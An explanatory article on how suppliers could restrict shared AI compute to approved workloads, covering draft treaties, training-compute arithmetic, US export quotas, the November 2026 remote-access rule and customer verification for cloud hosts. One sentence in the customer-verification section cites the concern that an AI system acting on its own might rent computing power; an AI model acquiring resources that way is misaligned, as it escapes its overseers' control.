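# Restricting Internationally Shared Compute to Approved Workloads

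## What shared compute is and what restricting it means

Shared compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) that one state, company or international body gives to another state or subsidises for it. Under several proposed international agreements on AI, a country that accepts limits on what it builds gets to use chips that it could not otherwise afford or obtain. Suppliers worry that the chips will be used for frontier training, the training of models at or near the largest scale and highest capability of their time. The offer therefore usually comes with terms that define an approved workload, a computing job that the recipient may run on the chips. Whether a supplier can enforce these terms depends partly on the hardware and partly on what "approved" means, which varies among the published proposals.

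### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Each operation is a FLOP, and the size of a model's training is usually measured by the total FLOP used. Policy papers tend to use the Nvidia H100 as their reference chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives its speed as about 989 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, and the price of sixteen H100s as roughly $500,000 in 2025. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI.

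A model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the model guesses each next word in a huge body of text, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch of wrong guesses. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specialized set of material, such as court records or a language that the original text barely covered. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone types a question, the chips compute an answer without changing the parameters.

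The same chips can train models, adapt them or power applications. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts this flexibility among the reasons to share compute, since a recipient can switch between uses as its needs change. The flexibility also makes it hard for a supplier to rule out one of those uses.

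Training at scale takes many chips because a single chip would be far too slow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 989 trillion operations a second, which Scher and colleagues treat as a realistic if optimistic rate for a working H100, one chip would take about 640 years. Ten thousand chips would take a little over three weeks, but only if they worked as a single machine. Each chip processes a share of the data or holds a part of the model, and all the chips have to combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step. The cables between them therefore carry very heavy traffic throughout the run.

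Unlike large-scale training, inference can be split among many small groups of chips that don't exchange data, because a handful of chips can usually hold a finished model and each user's question can be processed separately. Scher and colleagues conclude that, with the algorithms of 2025, chips connected by slow cables can do inference but cannot practically do large-scale training. They acknowledge complications, including reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts that are then scored. Producing those attempts is inference, so a reinforcement learning job looks like ordinary use for part of its running time.

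### Two ways of handing it over

In hosted access, the recipient uses chips over the internet while the chips stay in a data centre that someone else runs. For example, staff at an agricultural institute in Malawi might log in to sixty-four chips in a Norwegian data centre. The data centre's operator, or host, meters the use, keeps the account records and can close the account within minutes.

With delivered hardware, the supplier might send eight servers with eight chips each by air freight to Lilongwe, where the institute's own technicians install them. The supplier has a record of the delivery, but after that it knows only what the institute chooses to report, unless it sends inspectors or has built some control into the chips.

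Some cases fall in between, such as a data centre that a foreign company runs inside the recipient's borders. This still counts as hosted access, although the recipient's police could enter the building. Hosting also varies in how much it lets the customer do. Dennis and colleagues distinguish infrastructure-as-a-service, where the customer gets direct virtual access to the hardware and can develop new kinds of model on it, from platform-as-a-service, where the customer works with tools the provider has already set up. A host that offers only platform-as-a-service limits what its customers can do even without a list of approved workloads.

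### What was on offer by early 2025

By then, governments had built a fair amount of public compute, mostly for their own researchers. Dennis and colleagues name the National AI Research Resource in the United States, Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers. They note that such programmes are overwhelmingly in high-income countries and may widen the gap that sharing compute is meant to close.

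Support for developing states consisted mainly of money and pledges. In 2024 the United States promised $100 million, through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. Its export credit bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy access to AI technology, provided it was American. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 included an innovation lab for local entrepreneurs in a $1 billion digital programme. France's national AI commission recommended going further, with a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, as Belfield recounts.

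These sums are small beside the budgets of the large AI companies, but they would still buy a nontrivial amount of compute. At the 2025 price of an H100, $100 million would buy about 3,200 chips, not counting buildings, power and cabling. Linked together, those chips could repeat a training run of GPT-4's size in about ten weeks. A run of that size is far behind the 2026 frontier, but it is still larger than some of the draft treaties would allow.

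### What the proposals offer, and what they ask for

Dennis and colleagues list options but don't draft treaty text. States could pool compute, much as European governments pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or they could subsidise chips or cloud services for chosen developers. Dennis and colleagues expect that states will rarely give each other chips outright, because the leading AI states value control over chips too highly. Hosted access to compute suits a cautious donor better because the donor can adjust or withdraw it.

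Dennis and colleagues want the intended users to help work out the criteria for access to a common pool of compute. Their example criteria are the user's location and whether the user means to produce benefits for low- and middle-income countries. They also suggest that a sharing scheme may need monitoring to verify safe development practices. They point out a tension between two motives for sharing. One is to give poorer countries more say over how AI develops, and the other is to secure those countries' adherence to safety rules or their support for a powerful state's foreign policy. A recipient that wants compute for independence has the most reason to resent a list of approved jobs, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing.

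Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, would attach the conditions to whole countries. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, which he models on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. This would put pressure on states because chips quickly go out of date. A state can stockpile this year's chips, but within a few years it will need new ones to stay competitive, and exporters can then refuse to supply them. The agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, which could include help with skills and compute infrastructure.

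Once a country passes the test, its own regulator oversees individual training runs. It might require a risk assessment or prior approval for the very largest runs, and it would exempt small ones. Belfield does not specify how many chips count as a "large quantity", how much infrastructure help the agency would give, or who would pay for it. He also sketches a middle course, in which exporters send chips with deliberately limited networking to states that would not receive normal ones. He concedes that the agreement would give states an incentive to smuggle chips and to look for training methods that need fewer of them. He also concedes that rich importers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent it. He answers that American export controls already create the same incentives and, unlike his agreement, give an excluded state no path to readmission.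 That answer is stronger for China, which the controls target directly, than for a small state that can buy chips today.

The MIRI draft is far more detailed. Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition under the United States and China, with a technical body to supervise its members. Several of the fifteen articles bear on shared compute:

- Article IV bans training above a fixed size (10²⁴ FLOP) and requires prior approval for runs above a hundredth of that. An applicant must disclose its training code and data, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must consent in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can make exceptions, for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, for example. Smaller runs need no permission.
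- Article V moves every cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s into a declared site that inspectors can visit.
- Article VI gives sales of chips to members a presumption of approval, and sales to everyone else a presumption of denial.
- Article VII provides for continuous checks on what the chips at declared sites are doing, and for switching them off where the checks cannot give enough assurance.
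- Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and encourages work on specific applications such as diagnostics, drug discovery and climate modelling.

Article VIII would also forbid members to assist prohibited research, and it would count hosting such research, or providing controlled chips for it, as assistance. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The drafters want each of the three states to be responsible for stopping its part. A host could therefore be in breach because of what a recipient's researchers did on its machines.

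No article requires anyone to supply compute. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as an inducement to join, and their preamble affirms the aim of preserving access to AI's benefits, but members only get permission to buy and own chips and to run them under inspection. A country with no money for chips gains little from a presumption that its purchase will go through. A member that withdraws must first give up or disable its large clusters. Non-members could still rent chips inside member states. The drafters rely on monitoring of those sites to catch misuse and note that members could ban such rentals later if necessary.

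Other draft treaties focus on the size of training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above some threshold of training compute, though the proposed thresholds vary widely. A few would reserve the largest permitted runs for one joint institution, such as the Joint AI Safety Laboratory in Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Under that design, no recipient could use its shared chips for such a run, whatever the run's purpose.

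### Four meanings of "approved"

These proposals contain four tests, and a sharing programme could adopt one or more of them. It could forbid training above a certain size, or allow only certain types of job (such as inference), certain purposes (such as public health) or certain users.

Suppose a national laboratory asks for 128 H100s for thirty days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, to train a model in the country's main language. The laboratory is civilian but does some work for the defence ministry. It could train a new model from scratch, or use the same compute to adapt an existing model whose developer has published its parameters. The table applies one plausible version of each test to both plans. The size limits come from Scher and colleagues, and the other three rules are illustrative.

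| Rule | Train a new model | Adapt an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a fixed size | Allowed, with prior approval | Refused |
| Only inference and fine-tuning | Refused | Allowed |
| Only health, education and local languages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only users with no military ties | Refused | Refused |

The job in the top row is refused because Scher and colleagues set a limit ten times lower for further training of models that predate the treaty. Many of those models have already had more training than the treaty would permit, and nobody can recall parameters that are public, so the drafters try to stop developers from adding much more. A programme that allowed only fine-tuning, as a precaution, would approve this job.

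The purpose test is less clear than it appears in the table. Dennis and colleagues treat this kind of project as a main reason to share compute, because most leading models work best in English. But a programme that borrowed the wording of Article VIII would favour specific applications over general-purpose systems, and a model that can discuss anything in the national language is not really a specific application. Two officials acting in good faith could disagree about whether the project qualifies.

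The tests also differ in what a host must find out to apply them. The computation reveals very little about its purpose, since the same run can produce a model that translates clinic leaflets and intercepted messages equally well. A list of approved users protects the supplier only while the people on the list are the ones using the chips. To enforce a rule about job types, the host has to infer the kind of computation from the machines' behaviour or the customer's records. A size limit requires the least information, because a host that knows how many chips a customer had, and for how long, can calculate the maximum computation the customer could have run without inspecting the work.

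## Limiting the size of an allocation

To find the most that a recipient could have trained, a host multiplies four numbers:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job reaches in practice. Large training runs fall well below the maker's stated peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second each and 40% utilisation, a recipient with 1,000 H100s for a year (about 31.5 million seconds) could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

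*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists this kind of measurement as one of the main reasons to govern AI through its hardware. A supplier can count chips because they are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can easily copy.

### What 1,000 chips can train

A training run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act places extra safety duties on the developer of a general-purpose model. It would still be only about a fortieth the size of the run for Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 40,000 H100-years, or the work of 40,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation. No such estimates exist for the closed frontier models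 of 2026, so this comparison uses Grok 4 to represent the frontier.

| Threshold or training run | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: approval required | 10²² | 7 hours |
| Same draft: ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 3 days |
| Same draft: ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| EU: extra duties for the developer | 10²⁵ | 9.6 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 years |
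| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years |

A plain size limit works very well against the largest training runs. A recipient with 1,000 H100s could not repeat Grok 4's training in any useful amount of time, whatever it told the host about its plans. But within a month, the same recipient could exceed the threshold above which the treaty draft bans training outright. In about three months, it could match the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

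The times in the table assume ordinary use, but a host that wants a guarantee needs to know the most computation the chips could deliver. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, but with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16, which doubles an H100's peak speed. At that rate, 1,000 chips would deliver 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If the recipient could keep them at their 8-bit peak all year, the total would be about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the first estimate.

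A cautious host would base its limit on the highest figure, the theoretical peak. It could then allocate at most about 8,000 H100s for a year and be certain that nobody could match Grok 4's total. At the same peak, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty draft allows outside declared sites, could just reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. In practice, they would need two years under the draft's assumptions.

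A developer could try to make a run look smaller by counting every two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, so the draft also requires using whichever count is higher.

### Size limits in American export rules

American officials write their size limits in total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast a chip is:

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second × bit length**

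Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, which explains the factor of 2. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a rating of 15,832. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations, but each counts for half as much, so the rating stays the same.

Capping TPP rather than the number of chips prevents a recipient from exceeding its allotted computing power by switching to faster chips. Nvidia's later B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so a recipient that replaced 1,000 H100s with 1,000 B200s would more than double its computing power without exceeding a cap of 1,000 chips. A cap equal to the total TPP of 1,000 H100s would allow only about 440 B200s. However, TPP doesn't account for memory, and because it measures only speed, a TPP cap limits the size of a training run only when combined with a time limit.

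In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, used TPP to set national quotas in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule concerned chip sales rather than gifts or subsidised access, but its quotas show how much computing power one very cautious supplier thought it could safely let other countries have.

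Eighteen close allies faced no cap, and arms-embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of denial. BIS set a default allocation of 790 million TPP for each other country, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2025). It would presumptively approve licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. A government that gave satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much. Defense One (2025) reported the basic quota as 50,000 GPUs, the type of processor that includes the H100.

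A separate exception for small orders let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated this to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The conversions below use the H100 and B200 ratings from the National Law Review (2026), and the yearly totals assume 40% utilisation.

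| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, per year, no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| One country, default | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| One country, doubled | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 44,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

Under these quotas, a single customer could have bought enough chips without a licence to repeat GPT-4's training in about eleven months. A country that used its whole default quota for one data centre could have matched Grok 4's training in under ten months. The quota would have left such a country with far fewer chips than the companies that were buying hundreds of thousands, but it would not have prevented the country from training a frontier model by 2025 standards.

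A country could hold more chips than its quota, because some chips did not count towards it. The White House said that small orders were excluded. Chips for data centre operators that BIS had vetted and approved were excluded too, because those companies got their own allocations, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. This makes some sense if the supplier trusts the operator more than the country, but anyone who wants to know what a country could train has to add up several allowances.

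BIS never enforced the quotas, so how they would have worked in practice is unknown. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the replacement rule, BIS describes the old one as a rule that "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule has a much lower threshold, 12 million TPP, but the threshold applies to compute provided to companies from arms-embargoed countries, so the rule depends on knowing who the customer is.

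### Pooling and saving up

The small-order exception also shows how separate allowances add up. According to another briefing on Mondaq (2025), the limit of 26.9 million TPP applied to each recipient in each calendar year, with no restriction on the number of shipments. A customer could therefore have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. Twenty-four customers in one country, each within its allowance, could have received about 40,800 H100s in one year. If they had pooled the chips, they could have trained a model of Grok 4's size in the following year.

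The national quota was harder to stretch this way because BIS applied it to the installed base, the running total of chips in the country. A running total is the better design for delivered hardware. Chips that arrived two years ago still work, so a limit on each year's purchases would let the total grow every year.

With hosted access, a host might grant a recipient 1,000 chips for a year, or the equivalent 8.76 million chip-hours to use at any time. Both come to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a recipient with chip-hours could use 12,000 chips for a month and finish a run that would take a year on 1,000 chips. If unused hours carried over, three years' worth would be enough for a run of 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the size of GPT-4's training run.

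The host can prevent this by letting unused hours expire and by limiting how many chips a recipient uses at once. Both measures also make academic work harder, since it tends to come in bursts. A laboratory that spends six months preparing data will lose hours it could have used later.

Pooled chips are of little use for large-scale training without fast links, so Scher and colleagues account for links in their definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owners connect them to work on the same job. The draft also forbids owners to link small exempt stockpiles or move them between sites to avoid monitoring. It caps a cluster's total memory at 1,280 gigabytes to make training across many small clusters harder.

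Each host can apply these definitions only to its own machines. Two hosts that each lend 500 chips to the same ministry would have to compare records to discover that the ministry has 1,000. Even a single host can miss the total if a customer splits its work across accounts.

Some pooling would be desirable in a sharing programme. Neighbouring states with a common language have good reason to combine their allocations and train one decent model instead of several poor ones. But ten recipients with 1,000 H100s each could together produce 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the programme would need to limit the joint run as well as each member's share.

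### The same capability for less compute

A more basic difficulty is that a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year, as researchers find better model designs, training methods and ways to select data. Scher and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the requirement halves about every eight months, but the range is wide, from five to fourteen months, which is equivalent to a yearly reduction of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

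Training Grok 4 took 40 times the compute that the recipient's 1,000 H100s can supply in a year. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a model as good as Grok 4 would need about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year, 5.6 × 10²⁵ after two and 1.9 × 10²⁵ after three. After about 3.4 years, in late 2028, the requirement would fall to what the recipient's chips can supply in a year. This would happen in 2027 at the fast end of the range and in 2031 at the slow end.

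I would not put much weight on any one of those dates.

Ho and colleagues studied how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and their trend may not carry over to models whose skill comes largely from reinforcement learning. The recipient would also need access to the better methods, some of which companies keep secret. However, progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold. A jump of that size would bring nearly two years of the projected progress at once, perhaps with little warning.

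The treaty draft's own limits would weaken in the same way. Scher and colleagues note that the cluster size that triggers monitoring would have to fall threefold each year to give the same assurance about what people can build. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main argument for restricting research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than a cap on chips.

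### Jobs that fit inside a small allocation

A recipient doesn't have to wait for better algorithms if it can start from a model that someone else has trained. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two.

Fine-tuning a published model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This would take eighteen minutes on 1,000 H100s and less than a day on sixteen. The job is less than a twentieth the size of the smallest run that needs approval under the treaty draft.

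Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one, takes similarly little compute. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes 20 billion tokens of worked answers, and an 8-billion-parameter model is then trained on them. Writing the answers takes about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and the training about 1 × 10²¹. If the recipient buys the answers from a company that sells access to a better model, only the training uses the shared chips. The small model won't match the model that wrote the answers on every task, but it can gain much of that model's skill at a chosen one.

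Users can run an existing model without doing any training. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s could produce about 700,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, enough for about 14,000 copies working at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. The same allocation could be used to answer farmers' questions or to send fraudulent messages.

None of this is frontier training, so a supplier worried only about frontier training can accept it. A size limit does little for a supplier that also worries about misuse, because a cap low enough to prevent harmful fine-tuning would leave almost nothing to share. Sastry and colleagues similarly note that some narrow models are dangerous despite using little compute, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute controls. Scher and colleagues want to halt large training runs before anyone produces a model that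 could cause a catastrophe through inference alone. Once such a model exists, they argue, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

### A fixed cap and a moving frontier

The largest developers keep using more compute, even as the amount needed for a given capability falls. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grew fourfold a year for three years after Grok 4, a frontier run would take about 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 2,600 times what 1,000 H100s can do in a year. Over the same three years, at Ho and colleagues' central rate, a year's work by those 1,000 chips would go from a fortieth of the compute needed for a model like Grok 4 to about two thirds of it.

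Under a fixed cap, a recipient falls further behind the frontier over time but gets closer to any given level of capability. A supplier that mainly wants to stay ahead can therefore leave the cap at 1,000 chips for years. But if the supplier is worried about a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, it has to lower the cap as algorithms improve.

Someone then has to decide when to lower the limit. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. BIS declined to set quotas for later years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry. Both arrangements make it hard for a recipient to plan a service around its allocation.

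Lowering the cap also restricts work that nobody objects to. If the cap falls threefold each year, 1,000 chips become 333 in the second year and 111 in the third. A health ministry that needs 200 chips to run a medical assistant for its clinics would have to cut the service that year, unless its software had become more efficient by then. The host could exempt the clinics, but then it would need to know which chips were actually serving them.

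## Checking who uses hosted compute

An exemption for clinics works only if the host knows that its customer is a health ministry and that the ministry's own staff are using the chips. Banks have a similar problem with money laundering, so the law requires them to establish who a client is before opening an account. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States government require the same of companies that rent out AI chips. Customer verification, often called know-your-customer or KYC, means finding out who a compute user is, who owns it and who it acts for.

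When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim wanted the government to learn early who was building frontier models and to stop foreign militaries from renting chips they could not buy. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would cost American companies business and push China to build its own supply or rent elsewhere. Their proposal did not cover inference.

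### From application to suspension

Suppose a software company in Nairobi asks a Norwegian host for 800 H100s for three months. The host first has to confirm that the company exists and that the applicant may act for it. Hosts usually hold a customer's name, billing address, card details and the IP addresses it logs in from. Seferis and Fist regard such records as enough to tell which customer runs which job in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). But these records mainly show who pays the bill, and a host that has never checked them can't be sure the customer is who it claims to be. Egan and Heim give another reason to insist on a real legal entity: an AI system acting on its own might try to rent computing power.

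Ownership is harder to establish. The Kenyan company might belong to a holding company in Mauritius, which belongs to a group in Shanghai. The host has to trace the chain to the ultimate owner and also look for control without ownership, such as a contract that lets an outsider appoint the directors. Much of the evidence comes from the customer or from public registers, and some registers don't list ultimate owners.

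The host then asks what the chips are for. It usually can't confirm the answer, but it can compare it with the order. A company that says it will run a customer service assistant has no obvious need for 800 chips with the fastest links, since inference can run on small separate groups. A written statement of purpose also gives the host a clear reason to close the account if it turns out to be false.

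Once the work starts, the host meters it and bills the customer by the chip-hour. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so 800 of them would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Egan and Heim chose total computation as the trigger for their scheme because hosts can calculate it from their billing records.

Above the trigger, the host would keep records, watch for fraud and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. The government could then make the host refuse the customer or cut it off. Officials would revise the trigger periodically as training became more efficient, and hosts would have to cooperate so that customers couldn't stay below it by splitting their work among several hosts.

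Egan and Heim see the power to suspend an account as a major advantage over selling chips, since an exporter cannot recall a chip. But suspension only stops further work. If the Nairobi company has downloaded a copy of its model every night, it still has the latest copy after the host closes its account.

### How renting stayed outside export controls

For years, American export rules did not treat renting out a chip as an export. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The National Law Review connects this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia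 and Thailand among the leading importers of advanced AI chips.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule much like Egan and Heim's scheme. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

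Congress considered a different remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled chips through the cloud. BIS pressed for the bill, and some members of both parties supported it, but the bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). By then BIS had put customer verification into two of its own rules.

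### Screening as a condition of sale

BIS wrote the first of these requirements for chips going to China itself. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau. It now judges applications case by case, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). The company that receives the chips must screen its remote users and keep out prohibited parties. The exporter's application must describe that screening and stipulate that the site will manage and limit the computing power it rents out, for both training and inference.

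The applicant must also list the remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. For a data centre in China, the list would presumably include nearly every customer. It will go out of date as customers join and leave.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each site's screening individually. A programme that shares compute with a few dozen governments could also review each site this way. It would be harder to check whether a site still follows the procedures in its application a year later.

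### The November 2026 rule

The second rule covers data centres everywhere outside the United States. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access through third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026, before the agency had considered public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a law firm's summary from 3 December, describes the same requirements as the earlier summaries.

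Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It takes 758 H100s or 334 B200s to exceed the threshold. If the Nairobi company does belong to a group in Shanghai, its 800 chips exceed the threshold.

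A restricted company that stayed just below the threshold could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. That is nearly half the compute used to train GPT-4 and about a fiftieth of that used to train Grok 4, so the threshold is low enough to keep a single customer far from frontier training. But like any limit in TPP, it doesn't account for how long the chips are used. On its face, renting 800 H100s for one weekend exceeds the threshold, while renting 700 all year doesn't, although the year-long rental allows about 160 times as much computation.

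The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by placing 400 of a customer's chips in each of two connected buildings. The rule does not make clear whether an operator must count together the chips it rents to separate restricted customers. If not, ten Chinese companies could each rent 750 H100s at the same site.

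An older control covers some smaller cases. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country. BIS now interprets this to include chips for a data centre where such an entity uses more than half of the computing power. The table shows how the two tests would apply to a Chinese company that rents H100s in a third country.

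| Size of data centre | Chips the company rents | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No | No |
| 10,000 | 800 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two linked sites of 5,000 | 400 at each | Yes | No | Yes |

The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has never left the country. This rule would not stop the Nairobi company from renting its 800 chips in Virginia, whoever owns the company. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have required the American host to check.

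### Two layers of checks

A rule that applies only to sellers who know about a forbidden use would normally give them a reason not to ask. BIS deals with this by requiring the data centre to check its customers and the chip seller to check the data centre. The seller must obtain enough information about these customer checks to show BIS, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

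If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller must treat this as a warning sign. Unless the seller resolves it before the sale, BIS presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use. The Norwegian host could therefore refuse to discuss its customer in Nairobi, but its supplier might then need a licence to sell it more chips.

The checks also have to cover the customer's own clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule applies when an unrestricted customer uses the chips to train models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to such a company. A Kenyan-owned developer could fall under the rule because of a client in Shenzhen. Data centres will probably need new contract terms to learn about such clients, since many existing contracts give them no right to ask.

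The duties continue after delivery. Even when a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use would require one, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS counts such a change as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Data centres that already served restricted companies on a significant scale need a licence, not just an application, by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so. The rule doesn't define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

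### Licences for five countries

The same rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable and can add other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but other law firms' summaries do not.

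Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence as long as the supplier reports to BIS each month. These reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the model and number of chips (National Law Review, 2026). For other applications, BIS will consider how well the destination country's export controls work and whether its government cooperates on enforcement.

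The licence requirement favours hosted compute over donated servers. A donor needs a licence to give servers to an Indonesian ministry, but an American cloud company can ship the same servers to its own data centre in Jakarta without that licence and rent or lend them to the ministry. The ministry then depends on a foreign company for access.

### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. Congress hasn't passed one, so the firm questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

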